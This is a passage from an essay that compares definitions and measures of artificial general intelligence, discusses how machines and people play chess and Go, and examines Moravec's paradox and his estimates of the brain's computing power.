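Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 for the other seven abilities. Its total would be 74 if the first three carried 60 per cent of the weight, and 46 if they carried 10 per cent. The choice of abilities is also open to dispute. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues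 give it a tenth of the total.

A total can also hide a complete failure. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent, although it couldn't retain anything from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and compare the condition to amnesia. The score for a single ability can hide a failure too. GPT-5's 4 points for memory retrieval all came from fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil, and it got none of the 4 points available for avoiding made-up facts.

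Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores, which is better than reporting only the total or only the lowest. Using the lowest would suit their comparison of a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, so the lowest score would show none of the progress between them.

Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter about tools than Burnell and colleagues. They say that long inputs cover up for missing long-term memory and that internet search covers up for unreliable recall, and they call these workarounds "capability contortions". But people use notebooks and libraries for similar reasons, so the objection is convincing only where the workaround fails. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long inputs do fail, because they become too expensive and unwieldy for work that builds up over days or weeks.

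Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". That justifies leaving out strength and precision, but movement also takes control. Two people with equally good hands can differ greatly at tying knots, and two programs can differ greatly at running the same robot arm. Hendrycks and colleagues do test some everyday skills, such as recognising objects, finding a way around a space, reacting quickly, moving a mouse pointer and saying how a zip should travel round a suitcase. A system could pass all these tests and still be unable to do a physical task such as closing the suitcase.

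### The claim that AGI has arrived

By these standards AGI had not arrived when the assessments were made. In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal Nature that it had. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Their argument, as Johnson and Daily Nous report it, is roughly this:

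1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No individual is perfect or can do every cognitive task, so general intelligence doesn't require either.
3. People infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models are at least as competent, across as many subjects, as people whom everyone considers generally intelligent.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

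They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third because very few people reach it.

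The second premise is a fair objection to the stricter definitions, which can disqualify every human being. But the tiers rank tasks by how hard people find them, and an olympiad medal, like skill at chess, is much weaker evidence of everyday competence in a machine than in a person. Todd thought the models of early 2026 were still worse than almost everyone at some ordinary things, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom over several weeks. Some of his examples may no longer hold for newer models, but supporting the fourth premise requires evidence about tasks people find easy as well as those they find hard.

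The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the third premise in the comments on Daily Nous. He argues that an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would behave intelligently, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin uses the example to argue that "intelligence" doesn't mean behaviour, and that a careful judge should also consider how a system was made. Someone who knows that a shop sells wax fruit has reason to examine an apple more closely. But the shopper can still test the apple by biting it, just as a tester can try a language model on tasks that its training couldn't have covered.

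Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that language models have no body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people did not think him less intelligent for it. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence, and that critics who require a body are biased towards humans.

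Another commenter, Daniel Story, replies that their own definition refers to what humans can do. If controlling a body is one of people's cognitive abilities, the alien may be intelligent without having AGI by that definition. Will Conner adds that many people want a body in the definition because it lets a system act, get feedback and adapt. Hawking could do this, and he had moved normally while growing up. His case shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that a system could acquire it without ever having moved. How a system acquired its abilities is irrelevant, however, if the definition is based only on what it can do.

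### Disagreements about facts and about words

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote one of the published replies to Chen and colleagues, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of this because benchmarks isolate narrow skills and developers can train for them. They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In an experiment published in 1964, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly.

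Much of this is a disagreement about facts, such as whether the models' performance falls sharply when a task changes a little. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research in which language models often agreed with people about how reliable news sources were, but gave confident answers in doubtful cases where people withheld judgement. They offer this as evidence that the underlying processes differ. The difference is also one of behaviour, which a tester could measure and a developer might correct.

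The economic evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is less relevant. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. They themselves object to defining AGI in economic terms, and low returns can have many causes, including slow adoption.

The rest of the dispute is about what "general intelligence" means. Chen and colleagues think a system can be intelligent without forming its own goals, like the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when asked. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count the lack of lasting goals as a serious shortcoming, and OpenAI's definition also requires autonomy. Both sides could agree about what a model does without a task and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. They could also agree about its score on every test but disagree because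 one side compares it with a single ordinary person and the other with everything that people can do.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to history to settle what AGI means, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition. But that definition measures only how well an agent achieves goals, regardless of how it does so, so it doesn't support their argument about underlying processes. It provides much better support for their demand for success in a wide range of environments.

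### Whether the goalposts have moved

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Chen and colleagues think critics demand more of machines than of people, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that those who announce AGI have weakened its meaning. The first complaint is an old one in AI. Once a machine can do something that people regarded as a sign of intelligence, they tend to reclassify it as mere computation. This tendency is called the AI effect, and people often sum it up with a remark attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Chess is the usual example, but people also came to think less of reading printed text and recognising speech once computers could do them.

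The usual reply is that the machine's success showed that the test was a poor one. After Deep Blue, for example, it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. Doctors would likewise abandon a blood test for a disease if they found it was often positive in healthy people.

This reply is sound when a critic can name something that the test was supposed to indicate and that the machine can't do, and it is stronger if the critic objected before the machine passed. Objections to the Turing test meet the second condition, because a simple conversation program had already fooled people in the 1960s. By contrast, "it's just computation" applies to any computer program, so someone who relies on it would reject any machine, whatever it could do.

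Even a series of poor tests can add up to good evidence if a single system passes them all. A chess computer, a speech recogniser and a translation program together show little about general intelligence, because each does only one thing. A language model that could do all three would show more, although a critic could fairly dismiss each test on its own. This is Chen and colleagues' best argument, but its strength depends on how different the tests are, and most of theirs involve language or symbols.

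### Putting everyday skill into the definition

Most of these definitions leave out movement, but Burnell and colleagues list motor control, of a body or a robot, as part of generation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the three critics of Chen and colleagues, has proposed five tests for AGI, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. He also co-authored the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, under which a system could score 100 per cent without being able to pick up an object.

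Adding movement to a combined score can change the score surprisingly little. If movement were an eleventh ability with the same weight as the others, and GPT-5 scored zero on it, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 52 per cent. But adding movement would greatly affect when a system could reach 100 per cent, because progress in the other ten abilities would no longer be enough.

Whether the definition includes physical tasks also affects what the arrival of AGI would imply. A system that matched people only at cognitive tasks might do a lawyer's paperwork but couldn't wash a patient or repair a roof. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. They note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

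Percentiles are a poor measure of everyday skill. Chess players range from beginners to grandmasters, so a machine's rank among them shows how well it plays. But nearly every adult can carry a cup of tea across a room. A robot that spilled one cup in twenty and a robot that couldn't lift a cup would both rank below almost everybody, though the first would be far more useful. For such tasks, the machine's success rate is a better measure.

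Finally, including movement raises the question of tools again. A language model has no hands, but engineers can connect it to a robot, just as they can connect it to a search engine. If testers judge the whole system with its tools, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, lacking a body no longer permanently disqualifies the model. They can test whether the robot can cook in a kitchen, for example.

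## What skill at chess consists of

Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen is an open task, and chess is about as closed as a task can be. Herbert Simon, in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), tried to pin down the difference. He proposed that a problem is well structured to the extent that it meets six conditions:

1. There is a definite test for a solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
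3. The solver can represent the moves that lead from one state to another.
4. The solver can also represent anything it might learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the physical world, the representation predicts the effect of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All this takes only a practicable amount of computing.

Chess appears at first to meet them all. The state is the position of the pieces plus a few facts, such as whose turn it is. The rules determine the legal moves, usually about 30, and checkmate is an exact test of success. Moving a knight to a new square always puts it there, whereas a cup that a robot puts down may tip over. Roitblat (2025) adds in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that the pieces' physical properties don't matter, so two computers can play a whole game without a board.

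But Simon had doubts about the first and fifth conditions, because a machine can compute far less in practice than in principle. Shannon had estimated that a typical game could go in about 10^120 different ways, so nobody can find the best move by following every continuation. A program has to choose moves by an approximate score instead, and the highest-scoring move may not win. The score also only predicts how the real game will go, so the program has to recalculate whenever the opponent makes an unexpected move. Simon concluded that chess may count as well structured over a single move but is ill structured over a whole game. Chess is still a closed task, but it is far too large to solve exactly.

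Simon thought there was no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. An architect starts without a fixed list of materials or a definite test for a good house, but can break the job into smaller, well-structured problems. Simon saw no reason why machines would need a new kind of method to do the same. Roitblat objects that in practice people do this for the machines, by choosing the problem, the data and the measure of success and leaving the machine to adjust numbers. But how much people have to supply varies a lot, even between two chess programs.

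### Deep Blue's search

Deep Blue used the method Shannon had described in 1950, with far more computing power. It considered its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, typically about six moves ahead for each side and further in forcing lines. It scored the position at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming that Deep Blue would choose the highest score available and the opponent would choose the lowest.

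Suppose move A leads to a score of +1 or +2, depending on the reply. The opponent will choose +1, so A is worth +1. If the first reply to move B leads to −3, B is worth −3 at most, and the program can drop it without looking at the other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves work without making the choice worse. With 30 legal moves in every position, there are 729 million ways for each side to play three moves. If the program looks at the best moves first, it needs to score only about 54,000 of the resulting positions.

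IBM's engineers, with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, wrote Deep Blue's scoring rules, which covered about 8,000 features of a position, such as the safety of the king. During the 1997 match, Deep Blue's special chips examined an average of about 126 million positions a second. Deep Blue had no training time in the modern sense, but the project had started twelve years earlier with a student's chess machine at Carnegie Mellon University.

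In *When machines take over*, Anicker (2025) describes the chess computers of Deep Blue's time as strong in chaotic positions that rewarded exact calculation and weak in quiet ones that needed a long-term plan. Kasparov suspected that a person had helped Deep Blue during their match. He never proved it, but Anicker finds the suspicion understandable because human judgement would have made up for the machine's most obvious weakness.

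### AlphaZero's training loop

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules but no advice about good play. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, which indicates how promising the move looks, and a predicted result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. The network's numbers are random at first. AlphaZero improves them by repeating these steps:

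1. It plays a game against itself. Before each move it explores 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has hardly tried.
2. It counts how often it explored each move, and tends to play the ones it explored most.
3. After the game, it adjusts the network so that the probabilities come closer to those counts and the predicted result comes closer to the actual one.

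Suppose the network gives a pawn capture a probability of 60 per cent and a quiet move 10 per cent. The search finds that the capture loses the queen three moves later, so 500 of the 800 continuations it explores start with the quiet move. The training target for the quiet move is then 500/800, or 62.5 per cent. After enough such corrections, the network gives the capture a low probability before any search, and the next search can explore other moves.

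AlphaZero trained for nine hours, played 44 million games, and overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after about four hours. Training was this short because 5,000 specialised processors generated the games. One processor would have needed about five years. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play only about 180,000. In its matches against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, yet it won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost 6.

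Roitblat's objection applies less strongly to AlphaZero than to Deep Blue. People still supplied the rules, the test of success and the design of the network, but not the judgement of positions, which Shannon had expected chess masters to provide. Stockfish's developers also later switched from hand-written scoring rules to a neural network (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*).

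### How people play

A grandmaster may examine roughly 100 positions before choosing a move, according to Anicker's article. With so few, the choice of positions matters a great deal. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found that the best players differed from good amateurs mostly by considering better moves, since they did not look much further ahead.

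In 1973 William Chase and Simon tested what explains this by showing a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a position for five seconds and asking them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three placed only a few correctly, so the master didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces, such as a king sheltered by three pawns, while the beginner had to remember each piece separately. Simon and another colleague estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of such patterns, and a familiar pattern can bring a suitable move to mind.

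The experiment tested only three players, but other researchers have found the same large difference with real positions. In 1996, Simon and Fernand Gobet combined the later studies and found that masters also had a small advantage with random positions, perhaps because even a random board contains some familiar groups. The original experiment measured memory, not choice of moves, so it supports the theory of stored patterns only indirectly. Players' own reports also fit the theory. Anicker quotes a commentator on the 2024 world championship who found the weak dark squares in a position ugly but couldn't explain why.

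Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, shows better how far recognition can go. Its network can choose a move without exploring the moves that could follow. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the network's rating in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests as 2987, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster on the same scale. The network may look ahead in some way. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a Leela network represents later moves internally, even though nobody programmed it to search. Still, its rating makes strategic skill look less different from everyday skill, since much of strategic skill seems to consist of recognising things quickly without being able to say how.

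### What chess skill says about a person

Playing chess well does not seem to take exceptional general intelligence, because good players do not do much better than others on mental tests. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined the existing studies in 2016 and found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Fluid reasoning thus accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in chess skill (0.24 squared). The correlation was 0.32 among young people and only 0.11 among adults.

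Part of the reason may be that people who find chess difficult give it up, so the adults who still play are more alike than people in general. Years of practice could also make up for differences in reasoning. Either way, a high chess rating is weak evidence that an adult reasons unusually well. Studies like these can't reveal a link with everyday skills such as recognising a face, because nearly everybody has them.

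Learning chess might still make people better at other things, an effect called transfer. In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Gobet combined 24 studies of chess teaching in schools and found an average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation in mathematics, reading and general mental skills. However, almost none of the studies had an active control group, meaning children who did some other new and enjoyable activity, so researchers can't tell whether chess helped or whether the children responded to novelty and attention.

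Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments of their own. In the larger one, with 233 children, one group learned chess for 25 hours, another learned draughts and a third did neither. Afterwards, the three groups showed no statistically significant difference in mathematical problem solving. The second experiment, with 52 children and Go in place of draughts, also showed no significant difference. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that what people learn from chess is mostly specific to chess.

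### Hofstadter's guess

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. A program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might decline a game because it would rather talk about poetry. The guess depends on two premises:

1. To beat everyone at chess, a program needs something like a strong player's judgement.
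2. Only general intelligence can supply that judgement.

Roitblat replies that programmers reduced chess to the much simpler problem of searching a tree of moves. That counts against the first premise, since Deep Blue's judgement was crude compared with Kasparov's and it won by calculating more. But the judgement it did have came from the chess masters who advised the engineers, so someone could still argue that general intelligence was necessary and that people supplied it.

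AlphaZero removes this defence. It relied far more on judgement than Deep Blue did, so the first premise looks quite reasonable in its case. But it acquired that judgement from chess games alone, and it couldn't talk about poetry or anything else, so the second premise failed. Because people use general abilities to learn chess, by reading books and listening to teachers, it was natural to assume there was no other way.

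In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov but before Kasparov lost the match, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he now realised chess didn't require thought. This goes a little too far, because a machine that plays chess without thinking doesn't show that people can play without thinking.

### Where the machines' skill stops

Go provides the clearest evidence of how narrow such skill can be. Players place stones to surround territory, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, a program trained largely by playing against itself, is much stronger than any person. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it eventually won more than 97 per cent of games against a version playing at superhuman strength.

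Amateurs can easily beat the second program at Go. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the ring. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this strategy and beat a KataGo program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

The attacker had millions of practice games against an opponent that couldn't learn from its defeats, and human champions might have blind spots too if someone could search for them this way. But a champion who lost to the same trick twice would probably work out what was wrong. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, and in 2024 a group including Pelrine and Gleave found that new attackers could still beat it, mostly with variations on the same idea. KataGo seems to have learned patterns that work in the positions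 that come up in self-play, but not a rule about surrounded groups that works in every position. The result doesn't show that chess programs have an equally large weakness.

Chess programs also adapt less easily than people to changes in the rules. Deep Blue's chips had the movement of the pieces built into their circuits, so a new way of moving could have required new chips. AlphaZero was more flexible. In 2020 DeepMind and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik used it to explore nine variants of chess, including one without castling, but they trained it afresh for each. A person who is told that castling is now illegal will play the next game somewhat worse, but won't have to relearn chess.

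AlphaZero's training method is much more general than any player it produces. It also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separate network for each game. But the method needs exact rules, a clear result and a simulator fast enough for millions of games, which are roughly Simon's conditions.

### Language models at chess

Developers train general language models on all kinds of text, which presumably includes chess books and records of games. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a study of chess programs built from language models, cites a 2023 estimate that put GPT-3.5 Turbo at a rating of about 1750, the level of a respectable club player. Yet *ChessArena* (2025) reported that no language model it tested could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur.

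Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, found even weaker play. They had 44 models each play 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random, and only models trained to reason step by step scored above 50 per cent. Models without that training won 0.7 per cent of their games on average and lost 72 per cent through errors such as failing to produce a valid move, although they could ask for a list of legal moves. Against a chess engine, OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting reached a rating of about 758, slightly above the average player on the website chess.com.

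These results are hard to compare because the rating scales differ, and the format of the game probably affected them too. The 2023 estimate came from asking the model to continue the written record of a game, similar to those it had presumably trained on. Kolasani and colleagues gave the models no record of earlier moves, and found that performance varied widely with how they presented the game. Presentation would matter less to a player who understood the position.

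By 2026 the best models had improved greatly. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games in total against eight engines, then estimated its rating on the scale of Lichess, a free chess website. Their comparison also includes Queen, a model they trained to play chess and explain its moves.

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network, without search | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
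| Queen | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

On such a scale, a player who is D points ahead can expect a score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. Queen leads Gemini by 496 points, so Queen's expected score against Gemini is about 0.95. The ratings are based on only 32 games and are uncertain by at least 120 points either way, according to the formula Kolasani and colleagues use, so Gemini's lead over Sol may be luck. The human ratings come from blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, so the comparison may overstate the skill of a language model that takes longer.

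The models usually find good moves, but not reliably enough. If a mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 per cent, Gemini avoided one in 89 per cent of 1,000 ordinary positions and Queen in 97.1 per cent. If mistakes were independent, Gemini would play 40 moves without one in about 1 per cent of games, and Queen in about 31 per cent.

Queen owes much of its strength to Leela's network, which processes the board position and passes its output to a small language model. Novaknown emphasises that the language model rates only 514 without this network. That figure comes from an early stage of training, when the version with the network rated 1782, and it is a floor, since the model lost every game. Even so, the comparison shows that a small language model learned little chess from the same training without the specialised network. The best dedicated engines, which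 do search, are stronger still. Chessdom, a chess news site, has reported Stockfish passing 3700, though on a different scale.

A stronger player can also be worse at explaining chess. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) lists looking ahead, evaluating positions, choosing moves and explaining them as separate abilities. Queen is by far a better player than Sol, but it scored 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts in its explanations, while Sol scored 3.61. Sol judged the explanations and might have favoured its own style, but it also rated Gemini above Queen, at 3.30.

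Chess skill also doesn't simply follow from being a better general model. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of leading models played 40 games, without tools or a list of legal moves. On a scale that sets the weakest model at 0, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1325, o3 1009, the newer GPT-5.2 933, and Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model for programming, only 236. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says that the Gemini models reason with ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. Chess books are full of these ideas, so this doesn't show whether the models worked out how to play from general reasoning or learned it from text about chess. Developers may also have added training on games. To find out how much strategic skill comes from general training, researchers would have to remove chess from a model's training text, explain the rules to it afterwards,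 and see how well it played.

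## Moravec's paradox and its explanations

Skill at chess, however a machine acquires it, has seldom brought with it any ability to see the board or pick up a piece. Moravec (1988) generalised this contrast in *Mind Children*, in a passage that Gurevich and Blass (2024) quote at length in *On logic and generative AI*. He begins by defending roboticists. Moravec recalled that in the early 1970s some people who had written successful reasoning programs suspected that robots performed badly because less able researchers had chosen to work on them. He thought the demonstrations since then pointed to another reason. It was comparatively easy to bring computers to an adult's level at intelligence-test problems or checkers (draughts), but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility.

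Moravec's claim in this passage is narrower than the slogan that what people find hard is easy for machines and vice versa. He named a few tasks on each side and didn't say that the pattern held for every task.

Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, made a similar point in criticizing his colleagues' idea of intelligence. He wrote that early researchers had identified intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess or proving theorems, and had given no credit for telling a coffee cup from a chair or walking from the bedroom to the living room. In the 1980s Brooks began to build robots that sensed and acted without reasoning in the traditional sense. Marvin Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", because people notice the simple mental processes that go wrong and overlook the complex ones that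 work.

In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) had already called it a myth that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate while abilities people share with animals, such as recognition, were very difficult.

### Three claims under one name

People who cite Moravec's paradox may be making a historical claim that, by a certain date, machines could do reasoning tasks but not perception and movement tasks. They may instead mean that perception and movement require more computing than reasoning does. Or they may be predicting that machines will master the tasks people find hard before the ones people find easy.

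None of these follows from the others. A council's record of building ten bridges and no tunnels doesn't mean that tunnels cost more, since the council may never have tried to build one. Even if they do, its next project could still be a tunnel, because the price of digging might fall.

Moravec's claim accurately describes the 1980s. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a state champion long before, but the mobile robots of that decade could not reliably cross a room. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

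### Evolution's head start

Moravec explained the record by evolution. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has worked on perception and movement for about a billion years, and on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000.
2. The longer selection works on a skill, the better brains become at it.
3. The better brains are at a skill, the harder it is for engineers to match them.
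4. So engineers will find it harder to match people at perception and movement than at abstract thought.

The third premise matters because "human level" sets a different standard for each task. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (1999) uses arithmetic as its main example. Arithmetic was irrelevant to our ancestors' survival, so people now take minutes, and use hundreds of billions of neurons, to do sums that a few hundred suitably connected neurons could do in milliseconds. Even the rare people who are amazing at mental calculation are only about 100 times faster than average, whereas computers are millions of times faster. People are much better at catching a ball than at arithmetic, so a robot that catches as well as a person has met a higher standard than a computer that beats people at sums.

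McCarthy had questioned the timescale in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a reply to an earlier paper by Moravec. He noted that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms, perhaps single cells that had not yet developed sex. The version in *Mind Children* largely avoids this objection by starting with the first multicelled animals. Even a few hundred million years would be thousands of times longer than 100,000 years.

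The second and third premises are less secure. Erdil thinks the explanation captures something important, but points out that basic communication is also very old, and computers can exchange far more data per second than people can. Likewise, mammals have regulated their body temperature for a very long time, and a cheap thermostat can do the same for a house. A defender could correctly answer that sending data is much easier than knowing what to say, but this means that difficulty depends on what the task involves and not just on how long animals have been doing it.

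In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that abstract thought is a separate skill. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which could work out how to stack blocks in a given order. Narayanan replies that such programs worked only on narrow tasks with fully specified rules and failed on real-world problems. Reasoning about open-ended tasks requires common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves count among the things that are hard for machines.

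In April 2024, Gurevich and Blass told Google's Gemini that they had put two animals of one kind and three of another into a closed space. Gemini said there would be five animals, and still five a month later. It added correctly, but the answer for a month later also depended on knowing that some of the animals might have eaten others or had young. Gemini did somewhat better when they tried again in early May.

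Moravec had half conceded the point when he called reasoning a thin veneer that works only because much older, unconscious knowledge of the world supports it. If so, a machine without that knowledge should be able to reason only on tasks that don't require it, such as arithmetic and checkers. The evolutionary explanation can then explain why machines did well at some closed tasks, but it gives no reason to expect law or science to be easy for them. Narayanan offers his own account of reasoning only as speculation, though it fits the early programs' failures better than Moravec's does.

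### Skills nobody can explain

Minsky's remark suggests a different explanation. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but they couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. A programmer can write down the rules for long multiplication, because schools teach every step, but nobody can supply the rules for recognising a face.

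This explanation accounts for a good deal about hand-written programs, but less about systems that learn. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes how programs for reading printed text changed. At the end of the 1980s, programmers wrote detectors for the parts of letters by hand. Later programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers, who did not have to explain how to recognise a word.

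Forecasters who assumed that tasks would be hard to automate if their rules were hard to state have therefore been wrong. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a 2013 prediction by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that automation would depend on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency. Later learning systems proved that prediction wrong.

This explanation also doesn't separate everyday skill from strategic skill, since grandmasters can't fully explain their judgement either. Deep Blue could make up for its crude evaluation of positions by searching further ahead, but early vision programs had no comparable substitute.

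Learning also requires a supply of examples. People have put billions of photographs online, but few have recorded how hard their fingers press when they pick up an egg.

### How much computing perception needs

Moravec emphasized computing power above other explanations. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) compared human vision with the PDP-10, a computer that many AI laboratories used. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one simple operation, such as removing the local average brightness, on a picture of a million dots. Moravec estimated that the human visual system did the equivalent of 10,000 such operations every second, making it 1.6 million times faster. He reduced this figure to about 100,000 to allow for work that a clever program could skip. He estimated that computers and intelligent nervous systems differed overall by a factor of about a million, and thought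 engineers could close this gap within a decade.

McCarthy doubted this conclusion. He wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even on a computer a billion times faster, and that the computers of 1976 might already be fast enough if somebody programmed them well. He also proposed a test of whether speed was all that was missing. If it was, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision very slowly. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a single picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and he had already used several times that much computer time.

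This is a strong objection to the idea that researchers already had the right program and only needed a faster machine. The objection is weaker if the program has to learn, because learning from a million pictures, at 44 hours each, would have taken about 5,000 years.

### From the retina to the whole brain

By 1998 Moravec had a more detailed estimate, based on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its steps are these:

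1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. An efficient robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1 billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

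In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by comparing its weight, rather than its volume, with that of the retina's processing circuitry. The brain weighs 1,500 grams and the circuitry 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000. Multiplying the retina's estimated one billion instructions per second by this ratio gives 75 trillion, which he rounded up to 100 trillion.

Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each, or roughly 3 trillion a second. This is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would make the two figures agree. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one tenth or one thousandth would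 have sounded just as plausible. A better chess program would also have needed fewer instructions to play equally well, without any change in Kasparov's brain.

Several researchers responded in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusual tissue, flat and highly optimised, and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He preferred to compare numbers of neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which would mean only 1 to 10 trillion instructions a second. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but it would make the figure too large. He then tried counting the signals that pass between small columns of cells in the cortex, and got 10,000 trillion.

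Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can use two small neurons or one large one for the same resources. He admitted that the retina might do more or less computing for its size than other tissue. The estimates therefore range from 1 trillion to 10,000 trillion. If the price of computing halves every year, as Moravec thought it was doing, the lowest and highest estimates differ by about 13 years on when a machine of a given price could match the brain.

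### What Moravec forecast

Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030. He expected that by 2010 there would be human-sized robots with the mental powers of a lizard, able to dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By 2040, he expected a freely moving machine with the intellectual abilities of a human.

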